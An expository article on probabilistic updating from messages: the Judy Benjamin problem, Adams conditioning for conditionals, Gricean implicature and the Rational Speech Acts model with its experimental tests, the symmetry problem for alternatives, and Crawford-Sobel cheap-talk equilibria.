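| Three times as probable in Red Headquarters as in any other area | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
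| A third as probable in Red Second as in any other area | 3/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 |
| Three times as probable in Red Headquarters as in Red Second, and midway between the two in Blue | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

After the message, Judy should think Blue less probable if she knows that the officer had evidence *for* Red Headquarters, and more probable if she knows that the evidence was *against* Red Second. The popular answer of 1/2 is correct if the evidence bears only on which part of Red she would be in, or if Judy expects the different kinds of evidence to balance.

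### When the odds are extreme

Van Fraassen rejected the popular answer mainly because of an argument from Peter Williams about the case where q is 1. In that case, the officer is in effect telling Judy that she is not in Red Second. By Bayes' rule, that leaves her with three equally likely areas and a probability of 2/3 for Blue. Minimum relative entropy also gives 2/3. A rule that leaves Blue at 1/2 for all other values of q must either contradict Bayes' rule at q = 1 or jump from 1/2 to 2/3 there.

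Grove and Halpern reply that the two messages are not equivalent. An officer might give Red Second a tiny probability because Red as a whole seems improbable, so learning that this probability is tiny favours Blue, whereas learning that Red Second has a tiny *share* of Red's probability does not. McCutcheon calculates that, under the uniform prior, the probability of Blue tends to 2/3 if Judy learns that the officer's probability for Red Second is close to zero, and to 1/2 if she learns that q is close to 1.

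Even with the plain message "you are not in Red Second Company area", the effect on the probability that Judy is in Blue territory depends on the officer's protocol. Suppose the officer knows where she is and follows one of two protocols. Under the first, the officer picks at random one of the three areas she is not in and tells her she is not there. Under the second, the officer always excludes one of the two Red areas, tossing a coin to choose between them if she is in Blue.

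| Where Judy is | Prior | Sentence sent, first protocol | Sentence sent, second protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red Headquarters | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Posterior of Blue** | | **2/3** | **1/2** |

In 12 such exercises, Judy is in Blue six times and in Red Headquarters three times. Under the first protocol, the officer sends the sentence in two of the six Blue exercises and one of the three Red Headquarters exercises. Under the second, the officer sends it in three of the six and all of the three. Williams's 2/3 is the face-value answer, and it is correct under the first protocol because that protocol satisfies coarsening at random. The second protocol is the standard Monty Hall host's, with Blue in place of the contestant's door.

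Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, examined the same limiting case. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Bovens argued that the two problems have the same structure and should have the same answer, a probability of 1/3 for Red and for heads.

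Bovens retracted the argument in the same year. In *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, Bovens and Ferreira (2010) trace it to the error Shafer described in 1985 of updating on a proposition without considering the protocol. The protocol matters because Red has a probability of 1/2 under the second one.

### What else the officer might have said

Grove and Halpern's third assumption, that the officer only ever states the odds within Red, does not fit the story well. The officer began by admitting uncertainty about whether Judy was in Red territory, which implies that Blue was still possible. McCutcheon imagines Judy asking whether the officer has ruled out Blue. A "yes" would reduce Blue's probability to zero, so a "no" must raise it. If the officer would have told Judy that Blue was ruled out, then not hearing this puts her in the same position as hearing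 "no".

Suppose the officer checks every area where Judy is not and has an independent 1/2 chance of ruling out each one. The officer rules out Red Second but not Red Headquarters, and so reports that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly in Red Headquarters. This result has probability 1/2 if she is in Red Headquarters. It has probability 1/4 if she is in Blue, because the officer must then rule out Red Second and also fail to rule out Red Headquarters. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/8 in both cases, so Blue stays at 1/2.

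The officer might also say that Blue is still possible. If Judy is in Red Headquarters, the officer will have ruled out both Blue areas a quarter of the time, so the probability of the whole message in that case falls from 1/2 to 3/8. It remains 1/4 if she is in Blue, so the posterior probability of Blue rises to 4/7, or about 0.571.

This is more than the popular answer but less than van Fraassen's 2/3. McCutcheon argues that the answer should usually fall between those two when the odds are extreme, because a small area is usually easier to rule out than a large one, so failing to rule it out is stronger evidence for it. McCutcheon compares this to a poker final between equally good players, one of whom has 98% of the chips. Someone who leaves for a few minutes and returns to find both still playing should give the player with fewer chips more than a 2% chance of winning.

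Other possible messages also complicate the case against relative entropy. If the officer sometimes announced that Judy was in Red instead of stating odds, every statement of odds could make Blue more probable and her posteriors could still average to her prior. McCutcheon proves that the rule still fails if, when Judy is in neither of two areas, the officer is no more likely to rule out the larger one than the smaller one.

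McCutcheon simulated a more realistic officer as a poker game between four players, whose shares of the chips represented the officer's probabilities for the four areas. The players began with equal stakes and played many small hands, each representing a little more evidence. McCutcheon then averaged the two Blue players' combined share over all the moments when one Red player had about three times as many chips as the other. The average was 0.527 in games of 75,000 hands and 0.492 in games of 250,000. When one Red player was out of the game and Blue was not, the averages were 0.664 and 0.653.

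The 3:1 message can therefore count slightly for or slightly against Blue, depending on how much evidence Judy expects the officer to have. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical answer. The simulation supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular number, because nobody knows whether real evidence accumulates like poker winnings.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the relative entropy rule by arguing that a Judy who follows it charitably assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. McCutcheon (2019) replies in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, analysing the example behind this idea and a new one that favours inverse relative entropy. Judy's charitable assumption is about the officer's protocol, so it can justify the rule only for officers who leave out nothing relevant.

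### Learning from conditionals

The officer's message is a conditional, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" or "if A, then probably B". At face value, "if A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, which makes A less probable unless that case was already impossible or A was certain. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, give an example where lowering the probability of A is plainly wrong. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have evening drinks at a hotel, and Sarah assumes that they can sit inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will take over the inside area then, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks at the hotel.

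Suppose Sarah had put the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance of drinks if it rains at 90%. Ruling out the possibility of both rain and drinks would cut her probability of rain to about 4%, although nobody has told her anything about the weather.

For cases like this, Douven and Romeijn adopt a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley called Adams conditioning. The receiver leaves the probability of A unchanged and redistributes it within A to match the message. For any proposition C, Judy's new probability is

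P′(C) = 1/2 × P(C | Blue) + 3/8 × P(C | Red Headquarters) + 1/8 × P(C | Red Second)

This is Jeffrey's rule with the probability of Blue fixed at 1/2, and minimising inverse relative entropy gives the same result. McNamara (2024), reviewing the options for learning conditionals, notes that the face-value approach does not easily extend to uncertain learning, whereas Adams conditioning is designed for it. But Judy has to decide that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2 before she applies the rule, because the rule itself does not show that it should.

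Douven and Romeijn justify the decision by the intuition that the message contains nothing relevant to whether Judy is in Red. McCutcheon objects that the same intuition gives conflicting answers when the officer words the message differently. Suppose the officer has ruled out only Red Second. One officer might report that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly not in Red Second, while another, with a different reporting habit, might report that if she is *not in Red Headquarters*, she is certainly not in Red Second. Leaving the probability of the if-clause unchanged gives 1/2 for Blue after the first report and 3/4 after the second, even though both officers send their reports in the same circumstances.

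Douven and Romeijn recognise that some conditionals should change the probability of the if-clause. In one of their examples, someone has robbed and shot a jeweller. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber. To cover such cases, Douven and Romeijn give each possibility a weight that represents how reluctant the receiver is to change its probability. They offer no rule for choosing the weights and suggest that choosing them may be a matter of skill.

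The full model provides some of the missing guidance by making the receiver ask what led the speaker to utter the conditional. Marian says this because of the wedding booking, which is equally probable whether or not it will rain. The likelihood ratio between rain and no rain is 1, so Sarah's probability of rain stays at 30%. Eva and colleagues reach the same result by having Sarah also condition on the implied fact that something would keep them from sitting inside. McCutcheon's example is "if Romeo seduces Helena, they'll be married". The sentence makes a seduction less likely if the speaker has Romeo's honour in mind, but not necessarily if the speaker is thinking of Helena's father and his shotgun.

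A conditional can also make its if-clause more probable. Harry thinks his friend Sue has probably failed a recent exam, and he sees her buying a ski outfit. Tom, who is on his way to ask Sue for her result, tells Harry that if she passed, her father will take her on a ski vacation. Harry now thinks it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues attribute this increase to the ski outfit and hold that the conditional itself counts against her having passed.

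That depends on how Harry models Tom's remark. Suppose Harry starts with a 25% probability that Sue passed and, independently, a 20% probability that her father has promised her a trip if she passes. Sue is certain to buy an outfit if she is going on the trip, and otherwise has a 10% chance of buying one. Seeing the outfit raises the probability that she passed from 25% to 48%. If Harry then only rules out the case in which Sue passed but is not going, the probability falls to 40%. But Tom doesn't know the result, and presumably made the remark because the father promised the trip. If Harry conditions on the promise instead, the probability rises to 77%, because a pass would now explain the outfit.

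Eva and colleagues nevertheless defend one general rule, minimising inverse relative entropy. They argue that it is the only measure in the family they consider that also minimises the expected inaccuracy of the new beliefs, as judged from the old ones by a standard type of scoring rule. Before applying the rule, the receiver must *interpret* the message by deciding whether the probability of the if-clause should rise, fall or stay the same. For example, a scientist who expects a certain experimental result, and then learns that a hypothesis makes it probable, should become more confident in the hypothesis, while one who expects the opposite result should become less confident.

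Most of the difficulty then lies in the interpretation. Eva and colleagues prove that if the receiver decides the probability of the if-clause should stay the same, every measure in the family gives the same posterior. If the receiver decides it should rise, the rule does not determine by how much, because a smaller increase would always give a posterior closer to the prior. A full model would determine the amount, but the receiver would need to know how probable the message was in each state.

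There is little evidence on how people respond to such messages. Van Fraassen's surveys were informal, and Douven and Romeijn wrote in 2009 that psychologists had not yet studied how people update on conditionals. In 2019, Eva and colleagues cited experiments on reasoning with conditionals in which minimum relative entropy described people's answers quite well, but researchers had not yet seriously tested whether other distance measures would do better.

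## What a cooperative speaker could have said instead

In ordinary conversation, nobody tells the hearer the speaker's protocol, but the hearer can often work it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to help and asking what a helpful speaker would have said in each state. The philosopher Paul Grice developed this idea in a theory of conversation published in 1975. On his account, speakers cooperate with their hearers, who can expect them to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. From these expectations, a hearer can infer an *implicature*, something the speaker conveys without stating it.

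The best-known example is the step from "some" to "not all". If someone says "Alex ate some of the cookies", most hearers conclude that Alex left some, although the sentence would also be true if Alex had eaten them all. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the reasoning as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The speaker said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
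2. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all of the cookies would have said so.
3. The speaker knows whether Alex ate them all.
4. Therefore, Alex did not eat them all.

Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" are weaker and stronger terms on one scale. Under the protocol in the premises, the speaker says "some" with probability zero if Alex ate every cookie. The literal meaning of "some" doesn't include "not all", since a speaker can take back the implication without contradiction, as in this example from Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*: "Some of the students passed the exam; indeed, all of them did".

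The inference weakens if any premise is doubtful. Degen reports that hearers are more likely to infer "not all" if the question was whether Alex ate all of the cookies than if it was whether Alex ate any, because "all" is more relevant to the first question. A speaker who saw only part of the meal doesn't know enough to say "all", even if it is true. A speaker who wants to hide Alex's greed may avoid "all", so the second premise can fail when speaker and hearer have opposed interests.

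### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's argument either goes through or fails, and gives the hearer no probability. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned the idea into a calculation now known as the Rational Speech Acts model. It has three steps:

1. A *literal listener* makes a face-value update, treating every state in which the message is true as equally likely.
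2. A *speaker* chooses among the true messages, preferring those that would make the literal listener more confident of the right state.
3. A *pragmatic listener* takes the speaker's choice probabilities as the protocol and applies Bayes' rule.

In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to" and m is a message that is true in state s:

L₀(s | m) = 1 / (number of states in which m is true)

S(m | s) ∝ L₀(s | m)^α

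L(s | m) ∝ P(s) × S(m | s)

If m is false in s, all three are zero. The number α is the speaker's rationality parameter. At α = 0 the speaker picks any true message at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the most informative one. (Some versions of the model apply the same steps to a sentence word by word.)

Suppose a speaker and a listener are looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener gives the blue circle a probability of 1 after hearing "circle" and 1/2 after hearing "blue". With α = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle is therefore twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". Repeating the calculation for the other two objects gives the rest of the protocol.

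| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In 180 games where each object is the target 60 times, the speaker says "blue" 30 times for the blue square and 20 times for the blue circle. So a pragmatic listener with equal priors who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 3/5 and the blue circle 2/5. For other values of α, the probability of the blue square is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3). This is 1/2 at α = 0 (the face-value answer) and 5/7 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

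The answer also depends on which other words the speaker could have used. If "circle" is unavailable, a speaker who means the blue circle has to say "blue", while one who means the blue square still says it only half the time. After "blue", the blue circle is then twice as likely as the blue square. This is the principle of restricted choice from the Monty Hall problem. The table shows how the posteriors after "blue" change with the vocabulary, for α = 1.

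| Words available | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| All except "circle" | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All except "square" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Only "blue" and "green" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The speaker could also anticipate the pragmatic listener instead of the literal one, and a more sophisticated listener could allow for that. With all four words, one extra round of this reasoning raises the probability of the blue square from 3/5 to 7/11, and further rounds bring it closer to 2/3 but never above it. Game theorists usually assume that speakers always choose the best message and reason to any depth. Goodman and Frank find mixed evidence that people go beyond the basic three steps. In most experiments, participants did no better than chance when the answer required more steps, although in one more complex task about 15% showed signs of deeper reasoning.

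Degen applies the model to the cookie example. Suppose there are four cookies, and Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four. A speaker with α = 1 who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, the speaker says "some", because it is the only true choice among "none", "some" and "all". After "some", the probability that Alex ate all four is 0.2/3.2, or about 6%, compared with 25% if the listener takes "some" literally and zero in Grice's version.

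Prior beliefs matter too. A hearer who was 90% sure that Alex would finish the plate, and gave each smaller number a 2.5% chance, should still be about 71% sure after hearing "some" from the same speaker. Degen notes that people seem to use such priors less than the model predicts.

### Do listeners reason about the speaker?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom saw one set of three objects. Of these, 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 276 learned only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object it referred to. These bets supplied the prior, since some objects stand out more than others. The remaining 263 saw a word such as "blue" and bet on which object it referred to.

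The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about the speaker's words and at 0.99 with the listeners' bets. The 0.99 includes easy cases, in which the word fitted only one object or ruled an object out. Without those predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation was 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that only about 17% of these trials resembled the "blue" example, in which a listener can identify one object by thinking about the speaker. They repeated the experiment with a wider range of displays and compared the model with a simpler baseline listener, who combines the literal meaning with the prior and ignores how the speaker chooses words. The baseline fitted slightly but significantly better. Its correlation with listeners' choices was 0.89, against 0.87 for the full model. Without the easy cases,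 the correlations were 0.61 for the baseline and 0.52 for the full model.

The most direct tests of the idea used displays with the same structure as the example, such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. With equal priors and α = 1, the model predicts that 60% of listeners will choose the blue boot after either "blue" or "boot". The table shows how many did so in these displays.

| Experiment by Sikos and colleagues | After a colour word | After a shape word |
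|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 46% |
| Second | 64% | 45% |
| Third, in which listeners had to help disarm a bomb | 61% | 37% |

The bomb story made participants rate the task as more engaging but did not make them reason more about the speaker. Listeners favoured the predicted object only after colour words in the last two experiments. Neither the model nor the baseline explains why shape words had a different effect.

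Speakers, by contrast, were informative. In the first experiment, 94% of speakers identifying the blue mitt said "mitt" rather than "blue", and 90% of those identifying the green boot said "green" rather than "boot". For the blue boot, 32% said "blue" and 68% said "boot". A listener with equal priors who knew these frequencies would give the blue boot a probability of 84% after "blue" and 87% after "boot". Listeners therefore took far less information from the speakers' words than they could have.

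A high overall correlation can hide this, because the prior accounts for much of the correlation. In displays with two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, a listener who hears "blue" should reason that a speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt". But 79% chose the mitt. It stands out, and 69% of participants also chose it when they did not understand the speaker's word. The model multiplies its prediction about the speaker by this prior, so it still ranks the mitt first.

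Even when listeners choose the predicted object, they may not be assuming that the speaker is helpful. Goodman and Frank describe a game with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. The speaker says "my friend has glasses", and the only alternative was "my friend has a hat". Most people pick the face with only glasses. The model gives that face a probability of 3/4 at α = 1, but a listener who assumes the speaker picks a true sentence at random would already give it 2/3, because the face with both items could have prompted either sentence. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* makes the general point that a listener who assumes this can solve the simpler reference games. In the game with the blue square, the same listener would give the predicted object a probability of only 1/2, since two words are true of every object.

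These results count against the claim that people routinely reason about informative speakers in a single online trial. They are weaker evidence about conversation, where hearers usually know more about the speaker and why they are talking.

### Speakers who know too little or say too much

If hearers reason about the speaker, they should draw weaker conclusions when the speaker is poorly informed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this with two experiments of 50 people each. In one scenario, Laura's company receives three letters of a type that almost always contains a check. She says on the phone how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks.

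If Laura has looked at all three letters, "some" suggests that at least one has no check, and participants bet much more on two checks than on three. If she has looked at only two and found a check in both, she can't say "all", so she is just as likely to say "some" whether or not the third letter has a check. As the model predicts, participants who heard that she had looked at only one or two letters did not bet significantly more on two checks than on three.

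The second experiment used number words and found a finer distinction. If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one has a check, she has ruled out three checks but not two. Participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets. That figure excludes participants who doubted the premise, such as those who thought Laura probably knew about letters she had not opened. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller included everyone and adjusted the model for what each person believed about Laura's knowledge, the correlation was 0.95.

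The finding also bears on the debate, reviewed in *Approaches to scalar inferences* (2025), between Grice's followers and linguists who attribute the "not all" inference to a hidden operator in the sentence's grammar. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that a grammatical theory could let a speaker's ignorance block the inference. But they argue that such a theory would need further additions to explain a partial inference like the one about Laura's two letters, which the model predicts without them.

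Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, varied how much listeners could trust the speaker to choose words for a reason. They tracked the eye movements of 31 people following recorded instructions such as "Pick up the tall cup". One display contained a tall cup, a tall pitcher and a short cup. A speaker needs the word "tall" to identify the tall cup but not the pitcher, because there is only one pitcher, so a listener who hears "tall" can guess that the next word will be "cup".

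Fifteen participants heard a normal speaker. The other sixteen learned that their speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. This speaker sometimes named the wrong object or location, and added an unnecessary adjective in 197 of 234 descriptions (84%). If such a speaker always uses an adjective when it is needed, "tall" is only about 1.2 times as probable for the cup as for the pitcher. The ratio is 10 for a speaker who adds unnecessary adjectives a tenth of the time.

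With the normal speaker, the short cup led listeners to look more at the tall cup and less at the pitcher within a fraction of a second of hearing "tall". With the unreliable speaker, the short cup made no difference. Those listeners responded to the literal meaning of the adjective just as quickly, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. For size adjectives, the difference between the two groups was significant across participants but not across the ten sets of objects.

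*Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* replicated the result for these adjectives, and found it again when the instructions did not describe the speaker as unreliable. Listeners can evidently learn from the speech alone that a speaker's adjectives mean little. They also adjust to what they believe about a speaker's abilities. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* found that people playing a reference game interpreted messages differently depending on whether they thought the sender was a child or an adult.

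### Which alternatives count

In these games, the experimenter usually fixes the available words. In conversation, the hearer has to work out what else the speaker might have said, which makes even the inference from "some" to "not all" hard to justify. "Some but not all" is more informative than "some", just as "all" is. By Grice's reasoning, a speaker who knew that Alex ate some but not all of the cookies would have said so, and "some" should therefore imply that Alex ate them all.

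Linguists call this the *symmetry problem*, which Buccola, Križ and Chemla state in general form. Every stronger alternative has a partner that contradicts it. If both count as alternatives, the hearer can conclude only that the speaker doesn't know which is true.

The Rational Speech Acts model has the same problem. Suppose a hearer knows that Alex ate at least one cookie, cares only whether Alex ate them all, and starts from even odds. If the speaker can say only "some" or "all" and α is 1, the speaker says "some" with probability 1 if Alex left any and 1/3 if Alex ate them all. Hearing "some" reduces the probability that Alex ate them all to 1/4. If "some but not all" is also available and just as easy to say, the probability of "some" is 1/3 in both states. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the hearer learns nothing from "some".

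Degen answers that "some but not all" takes more effort to say, so the model should include a penalty that makes speakers use it less. If the penalty cuts the weight of the longer phrase to a quarter, hearing "some" reduces the probability that Alex ate all of the cookies from 1/2 to 1/3. The model can then include both alternatives, and the strength of the inference depends on how often speakers use the longer one. *The symmetry problem* (Breheny, Klinedinst and colleagues, 2017) examined a proposal of this type, based on informativeness and complexity, and concluded that it did not solve the problem in general.

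The linguist Roni Katzir had proposed a stricter rule in 2007, under which an alternative cannot be more complex than the sentence the speaker used. In Buccola's summary, a hearer may form alternatives by deleting part of the sentence, or by replacing part of it with a single word or with a phrase already present in the conversation. Feinmann (2025), in *On breaking symmetry by complexity*, explains that in the cookie example "all" qualifies because it is no more complex than "some", while "some but not all" is more complex and does not qualify.

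The rule makes an exception for phrases someone has just used, so mentioning "some but not all" could affect what "some" conveys. *Symmetric alternatives and semantic uncertainty modulate scalar inference* reports experimental evidence that making people more aware of such phrases can change how readily and strongly they draw the inference.

Schwarz and Wagner (2026), in *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, argue that Katzir's complexity filter does not fully solve the symmetry problem and also excludes some implicatures that hearers do draw. They would let complex alternatives count, but block an implicature if another sentence, no more complex than the original, could express the resulting meaning without it. On this proposal, "some" can come to mean "some but not all" because saying that outright takes more words, but it cannot come to mean "all" because the speaker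 could have said "all" just as briefly.

*Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* (2025) tries a different criterion. If two alternatives would cancel each other out, the hearer keeps the one whose structure is more similar to the sentence used. The paper describes this as not entirely successful, because relevance sometimes seems to settle the matter instead. Buccola and colleagues suggest that hearers may prefer certain basic concepts as well as certain words, in which case a theory of grammar alone could not list the alternatives. They present this as a research programme rather than a finished argument.

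Psychological evidence supports the idea that alternatives affect a listener's interpretation only if the listener thinks of them. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, most five-year-olds accepted the statement "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had. Yet three-year-olds show signs of drawing similar inferences in games where the alternatives are objects in front of them. The five-year-olds may therefore have had difficulty thinking of "all" rather than reasoning from it.

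Adults don't treat all scales alike either. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which adults readily inferred "not all" from "some", but much less often inferred "not hot" from "warm". Alternatives can also come from outside the scale. Degen reports that people find "some" less natural for small sets when number words such as "two" and "three" are available.

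Hearers seem to keep unspoken alternatives in mind for a while. In *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension*, Patson and Husband (2026) used a recognition test and found signs of these alternatives in memory during the experimental session but not 24 hours later. A hearer who recalls a remark the next day may therefore remember what they inferred from it but not the alternatives that supported the inference.

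Researchers who build these models usually list the alternatives by hand, which limits them to small sets of examples. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, used language models to propose the alternatives instead. In three case studies, the proposals were well suited to the task. The language models were less reliable at rating alternatives on theoretical measures, such as complexity, than at giving intuitive judgements. Any model that relies on the complexity of "some but not all" needs a good estimate of it.

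## Costless claims from a sender with its own interests

A hearer who assumes that a speaker wants to help can use that assumption to work out the speaker's protocol. The assumption fails when a department asks a minister for money, because the department wants a larger budget than the minister would grant with full information. The department's request is *cheap talk* if it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The minister can still learn something from it if their interests overlap enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that economists use to calculate how much the minister can learn.

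### How bias limits what a sender can convey

The sender observes the state t, a number between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver, who considers all values of t equally likely, hears the message and chooses an action a. In the standard version of the model, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one that side wants:

Receiver's loss = (a − t)²

Sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

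The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants one that is higher by b. Both sides know this bias.

Exact truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add b to each of them. If the receiver expected this and subtracted b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval contains the state.

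To find the boundaries, take two neighbouring intervals, one from x to y and the other from y to z. A receiver who knows only that the state lies in an interval does best to choose its midpoint, so the two actions are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. A sender whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between them. Otherwise, senders on one side of the boundary and close to it would gain by sending the other message. Since this sender wants y + b, that value has to lie halfway between the two actions:

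y + b = (x + 2y + z) / 4

which rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length w, their lengths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. Because w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

For b = 1/12, the left-hand side is 1/3 with two intervals and exactly 1 with three, so at most two messages can carry information. With two intervals, w is 1/3, so the sender reports whether the state is below or above 1/3, and the receiver takes action 1/6 or 2/3. A sender at the boundary prefers the action 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, which is 1/4 away from both actions, and is therefore indifferent.

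Suppose a government department needs anything from nothing to £12 million and always wants £1 million more than it needs. It can credibly tell the minister only whether it needs less or more than £4 million. The minister grants £2 million if it says less and £8 million if it says more. A department that needs £3 million wants £4 million, but it has no reason to exaggerate, because £8 million is further from what it wants than £2 million is.

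The table applies the formulas to other biases, using the largest possible number of intervals.

| Sender's bias b | Messages that carry different information | Share of the range in the lowest interval | Share in the highest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 1/12 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 13% | 53% |
| 1/100 | 7 | 2% | 26% |

Even a sender whose bias is 1% of the range cannot credibly distinguish between states in the top quarter. Low claims are more precise than high ones because they go against the sender's bias.

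A receiver should treat an exact figure from a biased sender as evidence only of the coarse category it falls in. Suppose the department says it needs £9.4 million. In one version of the two-interval equilibrium, a department that needs more than £4 million picks a figure at random from those above £4 million. The claim of £9.4 million is then equally probable at every level of need above £4 million, so the likelihood ratio between any two of those levels is 1. The minister should therefore grant £8 million, the same as after a claim of £5 million or £11 million.

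The sender also loses from this coarseness. With b = 1/12, the receiver's average loss is 1/12 without information, 1/36 with two messages, and zero if the sender always tells the exact truth. The sender's average loss is higher than the receiver's by b², or 1/144, in all three cases. A sender who could commit to a truthful protocol before learning the state would therefore gain by doing so. In cheap talk, the sender cannot commit to this, and once it knows the state it would rather exaggerate.

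A long relationship can partly replace commitment. If the truth comes out after each decision, the receiver can threaten to ignore the sender permanently after a single lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, object that this threat is not credible if the two can renegotiate, because carrying it out hurts both and they would prefer to start again. They prove that the receiver then cannot get close to the payoff that full honesty would allow. The efficient outcomes that survive renegotiation are typically compromises. The department might tell the truth and receive somewhat more than it needs, or it might inflate its figures while the minister, who knows this, acts as if they were true.

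### Babbling and interchangeable words

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. If the department picks its figure at random, regardless of what it needs, the minister should ignore the figure and grant £6 million. If the minister ignores all figures, the department has nothing to gain by choosing its figure any other way. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and it exists even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing.

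There can be other equilibria between babbling and the most informative one. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) discusses the case of b = 1/20, where the sender can distinguish one, two or three intervals. Both sides do better on average with more intervals, but they may not reach the best equilibrium.

As with the two meanings of "bank", more than one way of using the words can be an equilibrium. The department could say "less than £4 million" when it needs more, and "more than £4 million" when it needs less, as long as the minister expected this. A receiver who knows only the sender's interests therefore cannot tell which words go with which interval, or how many intervals there are.

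In some games with costly messages, theorists can reject an equilibrium by restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. That method doesn't work for cheap talk. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain that for any equilibrium with unused messages, there is another with the same outcome in which the sender uses every message, so none is unexpected. The sender randomizes between the unused messages and one already in use, and the receiver responds to them all in the same way. To choose between equilibria, theorists need some source of meaning outside the game.

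### Statements the receiver did not expect

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, took that meaning from ordinary language. If sender and receiver both speak English, the receiver will understand an English sentence even if the sender never uses it in equilibrium. Farrell called such a sentence a *neologism*, and the receiver only has to decide whether to believe it. The neologism "the state is in the set K" is credible if it meets two conditions:

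1. In every state in K, the sender would do better than in the equilibrium if the receiver believed the sentence.
2. In every other state, the sender would do no better.

An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if there is no credible neologism that would upset it.

Lai and Lim illustrate the test with two games. Both games have two equally likely states, s and t, and the receiver chooses a cautious action, an action that suits s, or an action that suits t. Each cell gives the payoff in state s, then in state t.

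| Receiver's action | Receiver's payoffs | Sender's payoffs, first game | Sender's payoffs, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20, 20 | 30, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Suited to s | 30, 0 | 20, 8 | 20, 8 |
| Suited to t | 8, 30 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |

A receiver who knows nothing about the state takes the cautious action, which gives the receiver 20, while the other actions average 15 and 19. Both games also have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state and gets 20. Suppose the receiver expects the sender to reveal the state, but the sender says "I won't tell you my type", where "type" means the state. In the first game, a receiver who takes this to mean that the state could be either will act cautiously, and the sender will get 30. The sender prefers this to 20 in both states, so the refusal is credible and the revealing equilibrium fails the test. In the second game, the cautious action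 gives the sender 50 in state s but only 10 in state t. Only a sender in state s would want to refuse, so refusing reveals the state. The refusal is therefore not credible as a claim that the state could be either, and the revealing equilibrium passes the test.

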